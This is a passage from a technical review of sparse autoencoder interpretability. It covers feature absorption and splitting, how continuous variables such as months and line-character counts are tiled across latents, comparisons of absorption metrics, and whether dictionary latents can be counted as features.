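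Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on that contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085's contribution and repeated the test on what was left, the large effect disappeared. So the model depended on the S component of latent 1085, and not merely on other information about the word "short".

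This evidence is strong, but it covers only one word in one dictionary. Across Gemma Scope, the best first-letter latents never matched the linear probes. At low $L_0$ they tended to be precise but miss many words, and at high $L_0$ they missed fewer but fired on more words that start with other letters.

### Measuring splitting and absorption

Both measurements start with a sparse probe, a linear classifier limited to $k$ latents. Chanin and colleagues increase $k$ one at a time. If another latent improves F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. In one layer 0 dictionary, latent 7112 responds to words with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to words with a capital "L". Using both instead of one improves F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. They regard such a split as harmless because both halves are easy to find. The latents that pass this test become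 the "main" latents for the letter.

Their absorption metric then finds words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent activates. For each of these words, it estimates the causal effect of every active latent on the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next-largest effect by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

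This metric is deliberately conservative. It ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the original word no longer changes the answer.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, replaced the causal step with a projection. They measure how much each latent adds along the probe's direction. Let $M$ be the total from the main latents and $A$ the total from other latents with a positive contribution. If the probe is correct and $M$ is less than the activation's own projection onto the direction, the word's score is

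$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose the activation has a projection of 10, the main latents supply 6 and the others supply 2. The absorption score is then 2/8, or 25 percent, even though the main latents are on. The metric can therefore register partial and shared absorption, and it works at every layer.

Its default settings count any positive contribution, however small, and leave out negative ones. Directions in superposition overlap slightly, so some unrelated latents will add a little to $A$, and we should expect a score somewhat above zero even without absorption. Absorption figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers use different settings and measures. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports using a minimum cosine of 0.025 and a minimum share of 40 percent, which it describes as SAEBench's original values. *AdaptiveK* (2025) distinguishes the average score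 from a stricter "full absorption" rate, which requires the main latents to be silent and a single substitute to dominate.

The trends are more consistent. In Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at about 65,000 latents than at about 16,000, and more at lower $L_0$, but no clear pattern across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs at widths from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in all seven, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design.

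In the blog post *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák measured first-letter absorption in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents. The rate was 12.7 percent at an $L_0$ of 22 and 1.0 percent at an $L_0$ of 445. These rates are about a third of those in SAEBench for SAEs of the same type, so absorption evidently depends on how the dictionary was trained as well as on $L_0$.

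### Do the two metrics agree outside spelling?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns first letters, but researchers have begun to use projection scores elsewhere. Dalili and Mahdavi, for example, extend the test to families of concepts. Dvořák's post gives a reason for caution, having applied both metrics to whether a word is capitalised and counted only cases with a single dominant substitute.

The projection metric found such a substitute in 12 percent of 130 words, compared with 3 percent for a random direction. The causal metric found none among 727 candidate words in Gemma-2-2B and none among 273 in the larger Gemma-2-9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 percent of the time, so failure at the task doesn't explain its zero result. The causal metric still detected a 4.5 percent rate of absorption for spelling at the same layer.

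Dvořák's conclusion that the projection metric over-reports is stronger than his data allow. The confidence intervals for 12 and 3 percent overlap slightly, and capitalisation is the only non-spelling property for which he had enough words. The causal result is a clear zero, but it only rules out a single latent with a large lead over the rest. If several latents share the information about capitalisation, the causal metric returns zero however often the main latent fails. Dvořák thinks such sharing is plausible. A safer conclusion is that neither metric describes a feature well when the feature is spread over several latents.

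More rigorous work hasn't settled the matter. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six SAEBench metrics and advised against using two of them, but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied absorption in 36 SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. It counted the words that a general latent misses and another latent picks up. This count had a correlation of 0.95 with the absorption rate, compared with 0.15 for the count of all misses. The absorption rate therefore seems to track one latent taking over from another in spelling, but this result doesn't show whether the same is true for capitalisation.

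### What separates the three

Splitting is an outcome in which several latents represent one feature. Absorption and tiling are two ways it can happen, and each can occur without the other.

| | Absorption | Tiling |
|---|---|---|
| What the model represents | Two features that tend to occur together, such as "short" and "starts with S" | One feature that spans several dimensions, such as a ring |
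| Can every feature be a straight direction? | Yes | No, unless the line misses the decoder's bias |
| What the dictionary contains | A general latent with gaps, and specific latents that fill them | Latents with neighbouring ranges, and possibly no general latent |

Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to hierarchies, in which the specific feature implies the general one. But the hierarchy need not be strict, because their toy SAE also showed partial absorption when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one. Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption can come from overlapping features with no hierarchy between them. In one TopK dictionary, the general latent for S missed 682 words and word fragments that start with S. A latent for the fragment "st" picked up 306 of them, but it also fired on "estanding". Almost none of the absorbing latents they examined had a range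 that contained the general latent's range or fell within it, and about half of the text fragments that activated them didn't start with the relevant letter.

The lack of nesting is weak evidence, because a latent that starts firing where another stops can't have its range inside the other's. The fragments that start with other letters are better evidence. Like the toy result, they suggest that frequent co-occurrence can be enough. Zhang and colleagues also found that in TopK SAEs the general latent usually still had a positive value before selection, but other latents outranked it. A gap in a TopK dictionary may therefore come from competition for places rather than from an encoder that has learned an exception.

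Tiling can create the conditions for absorption. Suppose every mention of a weekday produces an activation $g + m$, where $g$ is a fixed direction for "a day of the week" and $m$ is a point on a ring perpendicular to it, both of length 1. A dictionary might have a general latent for $g$ and seven latents that tile the ring. Whenever one of the seven is active, the general feature is also present. On a Sunday, the general latent and the Sunday latent have a total activity of 2, but a single Sunday latent pointing along $g + m$ would have an activity of only 1.41. This is the same saving as in the absorption proof. If only the Sunday latent absorbs $g$, the general latent fires for Monday to Saturday but not for Sunday. If all seven absorb it, the general latent is no longer needed.

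The two causes are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues report that weekdays have their own latents in Gemma-2-2B, and that 60 percent of these don't fall within the range of the latent for "time". Absorption could produce this, but so could a "time" latent that never covered weekdays. Co-activation doesn't distinguish the two causes either, because a general latent and the specific latent that absorbs it tend not to fire together, and neither do the latents of a shattered ring.

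A better test is to vary the day and compare each latent's value with the activation's projection onto that latent's decoder direction. For the general latent, the projection is 1 on all seven days, but the latent doesn't fire on Sunday, which indicates absorption. For a latent that represents only Monday's position on the ring, the projection is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and below zero on the other four days. A threshold between 0.62 and 1 would explain why this latent fires only on Monday, which indicates tiling. In general, if some threshold on the projection separates the inputs where a latent fires from those where it doesn't, absorption isn't needed to explain why it fails to fire. In a TopK SAE, the comparison should use values from before the selection step, so that competition between latents doesn't affect the result.

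The standard metrics don't make this comparison, and they can mislabel a tiled variable. Suppose seven equally common weekday latents never overlap, have all absorbed $g$, and are used to detect any mention of a weekday. Each one added to the sparse probe improves F1 by at least 0.07, which passes the threshold of 0.03, so the procedure reports a seven-way split and no absorption. With 24 such latents for the hours of the day, the result changes because SAEBench allows the sparse probe at most ten latents. All ten pass the threshold. The metric then counts the other 14 as substitutes for silent main latents and reports full absorption on 58 percent of inputs, although the dictionary has no general latent that could have gaps.

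## What do trained dictionaries do with real continuous variables?

The theory allows compact capture, shattering and dilution, so only measurements can show which of them happens in practice. Measuring is easiest on synthetic data, where researchers know the correct answer. Bhalla and colleagues tested their 48 synthetic manifolds before turning to a language model.

### Scoring compact capture

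They centred each shape and scaled it to an average length of one. Without this step, the large spiral sheets would dominate the reconstruction loss, and the SAE would treat the small circles as noise.

Their score for compact capture is called restricted $R^2$. It takes the test activations that contain one particular manifold, and looks at that manifold's true contribution $m_j$ to each activation $j$. A greedy procedure picks the decoder direction that explains the most variance in these contributions, removes the explained part, and repeats until it has $n$ directions. The SAE encodes the full activations as usual, but the decoder uses only the $n$ chosen latents, which gives a reconstruction $\hat m_j^{(n)}$. With $\bar m$ as the average contribution, the score is

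$$R^2_n = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m_j - \hat m_j^{(n)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m_j - \bar m\|^2}$$

A score near 1 indicates compact capture if $n$ is no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. The test is hard because the encoder must give the right latents the right values while three other manifolds are present.

The best budget tried was about four active latents, which matches the number of manifolds in each activation. This may explain why the score peaks there. With only three active latents, at least one manifold can't have a latent to itself. With many more, several latents contribute to each manifold, but the score counts only the chosen few. Even a budget of four doesn't capture the manifolds completely, because it leaves one active latent per manifold on average, and one latent can't represent both coordinates of a point on a circle.

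Restricted $R^2$ can also be too low for a good dictionary. For example, a dictionary can represent a circle with four latents pointing right, left, up and down. Once the procedure has picked the "right" latent, it removes the entire horizontal component, including the half that only the "left" latent can supply, so the "left" latent seems to add nothing. After the procedure has picked "right" and "up", the score is 0.5, even though the dictionary is as compact as non-negative latents along the axes allow.

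The benchmark is easier than a language model in another respect. Its 48 manifolds span about 126 dimensions in total, and the activations have 128, so the subspaces overlap but don't have to share dimensions as superposition requires.

### Five SAE types on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They analysed only the 16 of 25 SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance.

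They applied the greedy procedure again and increased the number of latents it could use. The variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions each manifold spans, so no small group of latents was enough. Part of this slow rise may come from the procedure's trouble with opposite latents. The published curve is an average over manifolds and SAE types, so it gives no separate count for weekdays or temperatures.

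The responses of individual latents are more direct evidence. For each SAE, Bhalla and colleagues took the ten most important latents for years and plotted their values against the year. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. A year such as 1987 might therefore activate one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. With this code, ten digit latents and twenty decade latents could distinguish 200 years. But each digit latent covers many short stretches of the helix, ten years apart, rather than one continuous stretch.

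Some of the digit latents may respond to the digit itself rather than to a position in time. Llama-3.1-8B splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token, which here is the "7".

For weekdays, they mapped the three-dimensional space in which the ring lies. They passed points from throughout this space through the SAE and coloured each one by the latent with the highest value. Different latents had the highest value near different days. This map can't show how much the latents overlap, because it shows only one latent at each point. A map of this kind always divides the space into separate regions, which looks like shattering, even when several other latents are active at every point.

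Several latents respond to the same stretch of a variable, so their response curves overlap, and their values rise and fall smoothly. This is why Bhalla and colleagues describe the result as dilution rather than shattering, in which one latent would stop responding as the next started.

They also measured the coupling between pairs of latents, which is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Couplings within a group should be mostly positive in compact capture and mostly negative in shattering. In Llama, they were mixed.

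The boundary between shattering and dilution is partly a matter of definition. Bhalla and colleagues call a group of latents shattered when the average sign of its couplings falls below some negative threshold, and diluted when the average is closer to zero, but they leave the threshold open. For example, if twelve latents are spaced evenly around a ring and three neighbours are active at any point, 24 of the 66 pairs can fire together and 42 can't. If the couplings are positive for the pairs that can fire together and negative for the rest, their signs average −0.27. This group would count as shattered with a threshold of −0.2 but diluted with a threshold of −0.5, so a diluted group can still be orderly.

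Different SAEs also fragment the same variable differently. When Bhalla and colleagues matched the latents of one SAE to those of another, the decoder directions agreed poorly. The match was much better when they compared only how the latents responded along a given manifold. The SAEs evidently preserve much the same geometry, but the individual latents each one learns depend partly on its architecture and training.

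### Months in Mistral-7B

Dalili and Mahdavi counted the month-name latents in a published SAE for layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They included every latent that fired on at least 20 percent of the occurrences of some month name and on fewer than 1 percent of other tokens. They found 77 such latents for the ring of twelve months.

To see which latents matter most for position on the ring, they then found the active latent at each point that contributed most in that point's direction, after subtracting what all the months in the same sentence had in common. Twelve latents were dominant somewhere on the ring. These twelve supplied 28 percent of the total activation of the 77 latents on month names, an average of about 2.3 percent each, compared with 1.1 percent for the other 65. Someone who looked only at the dominant latents would therefore miss most of the activation.

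The figure of 77 measures how many latents in Mistral's SAE are selective for month names, which matters to anyone searching the dictionary for "months". It doesn't measure how many latents the SAE needs to represent the ring, or how finely it divides the ring. A latent that responds equally to every month indicates that the text mentions a month, but not which one. It can pass the selection test and add to the total, but it can't be dominant, because the subtraction removes its contribution. Some of the other 72 percent is probably activity of this kind. The selection also leaves out latents that respond to months but fire on many other words too.

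Dalili and Mahdavi found evidence of milder redundancy in clusters of latents with similar decoder directions. They compared each cluster's size with the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 percent of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 latents per dimension in the Mistral SAE and 2.18 in one for GPT-2. Clustering by similarity misses fragments that point in very different directions, such as latents on opposite sides of a ring, so it probably understates how much rings fragment.

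### Counting characters in a line

Months and weekdays are imperfect examples of continuous variables because each value is a separate word. A dictionary might learn a latent for the word "Monday" whether or not the model represents the weekdays as a ring. The number of characters in a line of text is a better test, since no word in the text states it.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line of text. The model can continue text with a fixed line width, such as an old email, and put the line breaks in the right places. It receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to work out the character count, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

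The researchers used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, a relative of the SAE whose latents can describe several layers at once. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each latent's activation at each character count within a line. Ten latents varied strongly and smoothly with the count. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges grew wider towards the end of long lines, and two or three latents were usually active at once.

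Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a twisting, helix-like curve. The ten latents alone reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long and replaced the six dimensions of the activation that encode the count with their average for another count. Changing only these dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. In a separate test, removing them greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

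The dictionary tiles a real continuous variable here, but it uses only ten latents, fewer than the twelve needed for a six-dimensional basis with separate positive and negative latents. The tiling is also orderly enough that the active latents roughly indicate the count.

Gurnee and colleagues found almost the same ranges in dictionaries of three different sizes. They call the arrangement "canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. They present the similarity as evidence against Michaud, Gorton and McGrath's concern that a larger dictionary might keep cutting a manifold into finer pieces.

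Noise in the model's count may also explain why the pieces don't get smaller. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to read the count from the activations, and these were typically off by about five characters. Latents one character wide would have to separate activations that the model barely separates, so they would improve the reconstruction very little. If so, a variable that the model tracks more precisely could fragment into smaller pieces.

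The way they chose the ten latents may also hide the larger total. They looked for smooth profiles that depended strongly on the count, so they could have missed latents with irregular or very narrow profiles. They did find some splitting along a different variable. Three latents all covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one fired at every line width, another fired more on long lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line. Anyone searching for "about 30 characters into the line" would have to find all three.

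The fragments still helped Gurnee and colleagues find the right variables. They had first tried to study the task without the dictionary and made little progress, because they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Once they had the right variables, they needed the geometry to explain the mechanism simply, and they describe the many small pieces and interactions in a dictionary as a "complexity tax" on interpretation.

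### The same variable in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of this work on models anyone can download. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe to predict the number of characters since the last line break. At each model's best layer, the probe explained 79 percent of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 87 percent in Gemma-2-9B, but only 36 percent in GPT-2.

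T-Tech then ranked the latents of existing public SAEs by how much their average activation varied with position. In each of the three models, the top 20 latents had peaks spread across almost the whole line. Many had hill-shaped responses, such as one in Llama that peaked near character 62 and one in Gemma near 69. In Llama, three dimensions captured 97 percent of the variance among the average activations, so the 20 latents far outnumber the curve's main dimensions. GPT-2's latents were less cleanly tuned and favoured the ends of the line, which fits its weaker probe result.

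The replication makes it unlikely that the tiling is peculiar to Claude or to crosscoders. It is weaker evidence about what the latents represent. Because every line had nearly the same width, a latent for "62 characters so far" and one for "88 characters left" would look the same. T-Tech also tested the selected latents by projecting activations onto the space spanned by their directions. In Llama and Gemma, the projected curve nearly matched the original, so these directions contain the curve. The test doesn't use the latents' values, so it can't show that the SAE rebuilds the curve from them.

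### A 3D model with on/off latents

All these studies assume that the model represents a continuous variable and that the dictionary breaks it up. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that the features in at least one model are already discrete. If they are right, separate latents for separate ranges could describe the model accurately.

They studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a 3D object into a set of short vectors and then rebuilds the object from them. Each vector corresponds to a point sampled from the object. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on the vectors from 53,000 objects, with 4,096 vectors per object. The SAE had 512 latents, of which an average of eight were active for each vector.

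Position in space is continuous, and three coordinates are enough to specify it. But most latents were either on or off and fired in stripes at intervals along a single axis, rather than increasing steadily along it as one might expect. Miao and colleagues compare this to a binary code for position.

For each object, they also chose 16 latents and removed each one's contribution in steps of 5 percent, measuring the error in the rebuilt object at each step. In these 848,000 tests, the error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly, then levelled off. The rise was sharper for latents with a larger overall effect. In the examples they show, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding along it. When they replaced one position latent with another, parts of the object moved to a new region and kept their shape.

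We can't tell from the stripes whether the model is discrete or continuous, because a dictionary that tiles a continuous position would also have latents that fire only in certain regions. Repeated stripes could even come from Dora-VAE's input, since the network receives each point through a positional encoding, which usually turns a coordinate into a set of waves.

The removal experiment is better evidence because it measures the model's output. But weakening a latent doesn't move the activation to a neighbouring position. On a ring of weekdays, weakening the Monday latent would move the activation towards the centre of the ring, not towards Tuesday, so a sudden change on that path is weak evidence about what happens between two days. The decoder also has to classify regions of space as occupied or empty, and that classification can switch abruptly even when its input changes smoothly. A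 more decisive test would move the activation from one position to the next, as Bhalla and colleagues did with temperatures and weekdays in Llama.

The study shows that the output can be insensitive to a latent's exact strength over much of its range, in which case a simple on/off reading would lose little. It doesn't show that Dora-VAE's representation of position is discrete. Miao and colleagues attribute the on/off behaviour to how training updates features, and say their findings still need testing on text, images and other 3D models.

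### Beyond dates and numbers

Researchers study dates, temperatures and counts because they already know the order of the values and can generate an example of each. A clean curve is also most likely to appear under these conditions. The temperature template, for example, changes one number and keeps every other word fixed. In ordinary text, remarks about the cold may also vary in topic, tone and certainty, and each of these can activate its own latents.

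Fragmentation also occurs beyond calendars and numerals. The nine variables Bhalla and colleagues studied include formality, sentence length and political bias. For formality and sentence length, they used thousands of existing sentences instead of a template. The latents for sentence length again cover different parts of the range, though some are more selective than others. A search for groups of related latents in one of their SAEs also found a variable nobody had specified in advance, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

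The amount of fragmentation is much harder to predict for a new variable. The 10 latents for a character count and the 77 for month names come from different models, dictionaries and selection rules, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which variable is more fragmented. The published SAEs also come from particular layers. T-Tech found the character count easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B, and an SAE trained on a different layer might divide the count differently or barely represent it.

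None of these studies measures a graded property that a safety monitor would watch for, such as how dangerous a request is or how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Such a property could lie along a single direction from the decoder's bias, in which case one latent might be enough, or it could curve through several dimensions, as the character count does. An overseer couldn't tell which from the property's name, so they would have to collect examples across the whole range and check which latents respond at each level.

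## Can the features in a dictionary be counted?

Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 month-name latents in one dictionary for Mistral-7B, although the months lie on a single ring. The number of latents about a topic can therefore be much larger than the number of features. It can also be smaller, because a rare feature may have no latent.

Papers often treat the number of latents as the number of features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they trained SAEs at three places in each of 28 layers, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The larger dictionaries alone contain about 5.5 million latents. But He, Wang and colleagues suspect that their larger dictionaries for attention outputs split features more than the smaller ones do, so the 5.5 million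 latents probably include many fragments.

### How a dictionary divides its latents

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model of neural network scaling to estimate how many features an SAE finds. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

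Here $p_i$ is the share of activations that contain feature $i$, $n_i$ is the number of latents assigned to it, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. The model assumes that training divides the $N$ latents among the features in the way that minimizes total loss.

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough for each, and a second brings no benefit. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then gives one to each of the $N$ most common features, so counting latents counts features.

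Manifolds change this because a second, tenth or hundredth latent may still lower the loss. Michaud and colleagues describe the situation with two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones. The exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly the loss on a feature falls as it receives more latents. In the best division, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would help. The reduction for feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting these reductions equal gives

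$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

Far enough down the list, a feature's share drops below one latent, and the model counts it as undiscovered.

The behaviour changes at $\beta = \alpha$, where $\gamma = 1$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, each common feature keeps a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets, and the number of discovered features grows only as

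$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is $1.1/1.5$, or about 0.73. A dictionary with ten times as many latents then finds about 5.4 times as many features, and one with a thousand times as many latents finds about 158 times as many features. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature takes about 30 percent of the latents and the ten most common take about 65 percent.

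A small $\beta$ causes more tiling because the benefit of extra latents fades slowly, even though each one helps only a little. For example, if a manifold is present in 10 percent of activations and has a loss of 1 with one latent, then with $\beta = 0.1$ its thousandth latent lowers the total loss by about five millionths. A first latent for an on/off feature lowers it by less if the feature occurs in fewer than five activations per million.

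Even when $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, counting latents can overstate the number of features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the same formulas give about four latents per feature in any large dictionary. Because this ratio stays constant, doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found.

Michaud and colleagues also ran a simulation in which only the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off, with $\alpha$ again at 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the manifold. We can check the figure by equating the gain from one more tile with the gain from the next on/off feature, which gives about 3.3 million features for $\beta = 0.1$.

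### Which case applies to real dictionaries?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know either exponent for a real model. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked latents in Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Frequency was proportional to rank raised to the power −0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of about 32,000. They infer an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition that power is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and below any positive $\beta$. Both readings assume one latent per feature, which is in doubt. They also offer a "highly speculative" estimate of $\alpha$, 0.07 to 0.34, based on how language models improve with size.

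The estimate of $\beta$ depends on the shape of the features. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough to cause heavy tiling at any of the positive estimates of $\alpha$. But the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs didn't tile the spheres when the activations also varied in length. In the allocation model, this lack of tiling is equivalent to a very large $\beta$, which means that manifolds take few latents from rarer features.

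The directions of real latents give some evidence against extreme tiling. If 1,000 latents tiled a ring, neighbours would be about a third of a degree apart, with a cosine very close to 1. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found no large group of such near-duplicates. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours were all dead. This makes it unlikely that low-dimensional manifolds take up most of the latents in these dictionaries. It doesn't rule out moderate tiling, since neighbours among twelve latents spaced evenly around a ring have a cosine of only 0.87.

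### Curvature and the benefit of more latents

Researchers can also measure how much real dictionaries improve as they grow. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) did this for 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, fitting a power law to each layer's reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues had earlier found an exponent of about 0.18 at one layer of GPT-4, so using ten times as many latents removes about a third of the error.

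The exponent varied across layers, and error fell more slowly where the activations were more curved. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93 percent of the variation in the exponent among 42 layers, and intrinsic dimension (the manifold's own dimension) explained 81 percent. Geometry also predicted the exponent in held-out blocks of layers better than network depth did.

Curvature and dimension are strongly correlated in real layers, so Zaher and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds where the two varied independently. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell as latents were added, and curvature explained 9 percent. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with 4,096 latents. They conclude that curvature lowers the measured exponent in Gemma mostly by leaving an error that extra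 latents remove slowly.

This work doesn't show which features receive the extra latents. In the allocation model, the total loss falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a measured exponent of 0.18 could come from discovering rarer features or from tiling common ones.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives more direct evidence about the extra latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the change in error. The SAEs were trained on GPT-2 small and had between 768 and 98,304 latents.

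A latent in the SAE with 1,536 latents was classified as novel if no latent in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with it. There were 657 novel latents, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so they contained information it had missed. The other 879 resembled latents in the smaller SAE. Adding latents of this kind usually increased the error, because the SAE then reconstructed the same content twice. Doubling the dictionary had produced both new features and new versions of old ones, and the total number of latents includes both.

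The count can also grow when a dictionary has a separate latent for each combination of features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two dictionaries would use 20 and 100 latents.

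Researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents to look for latents that combine simpler features. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. With only 2,304 latents, it explained 55 percent of the variance in the original directions, so the large dictionary contains a lot of shared structure. They conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features.

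Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70 percent of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

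They also found that a general latent can weaken and then recover as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" detected 96 percent of cases starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it detected only 24 percent, and a separate "ab" latent detected 87 percent. In much larger SAEs, detection of the general prefix improved again. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that the lower limit had caused it.

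This is good evidence that growing a dictionary doesn't simply split every feature into finer pieces. But the 70 percent of 4,096 directions that persist amount to about 2,900, or 2 percent of the largest dictionary, and their persistence doesn't establish what the other 98 percent represent. The theory also excludes tiled manifolds, because it requires every small set of dictionary directions to be linearly independent, and three directions in a plane can't be.

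### Changing the random seed

Counts also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

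Two dictionaries for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their roughly 32,000 latents. For two Llama 3 8B dictionaries, with about 131,000 latents each, the figure was 30 percent. Pooling the Llama dictionaries and counting each shared latent once would therefore give about 223,000 latents, even though the model hadn't changed. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

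The overlap fell as dictionaries grew or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Leask and colleagues used L1 training and mostly smaller dictionaries, which may explain why they found matches for 94 percent of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. They also compared only decoder directions, which is a weaker test.

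The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 50 million, so a good reconstruction score doesn't mean that the latents would stay the same with more data.

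In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. Those that rarely reappeared fired less often and had little effect on reconstruction, but together they spanned much the same subspace in each run, so unmatched latents aren't necessarily noise.

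We would expect this if each run divides the same manifolds differently, and it suggests that counting dimensions gives more stable results than counting latents. The evidence for small, separate groups is weaker, because the unstable latents had an effective dimension about 60 percent that of the activation space, and two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance.

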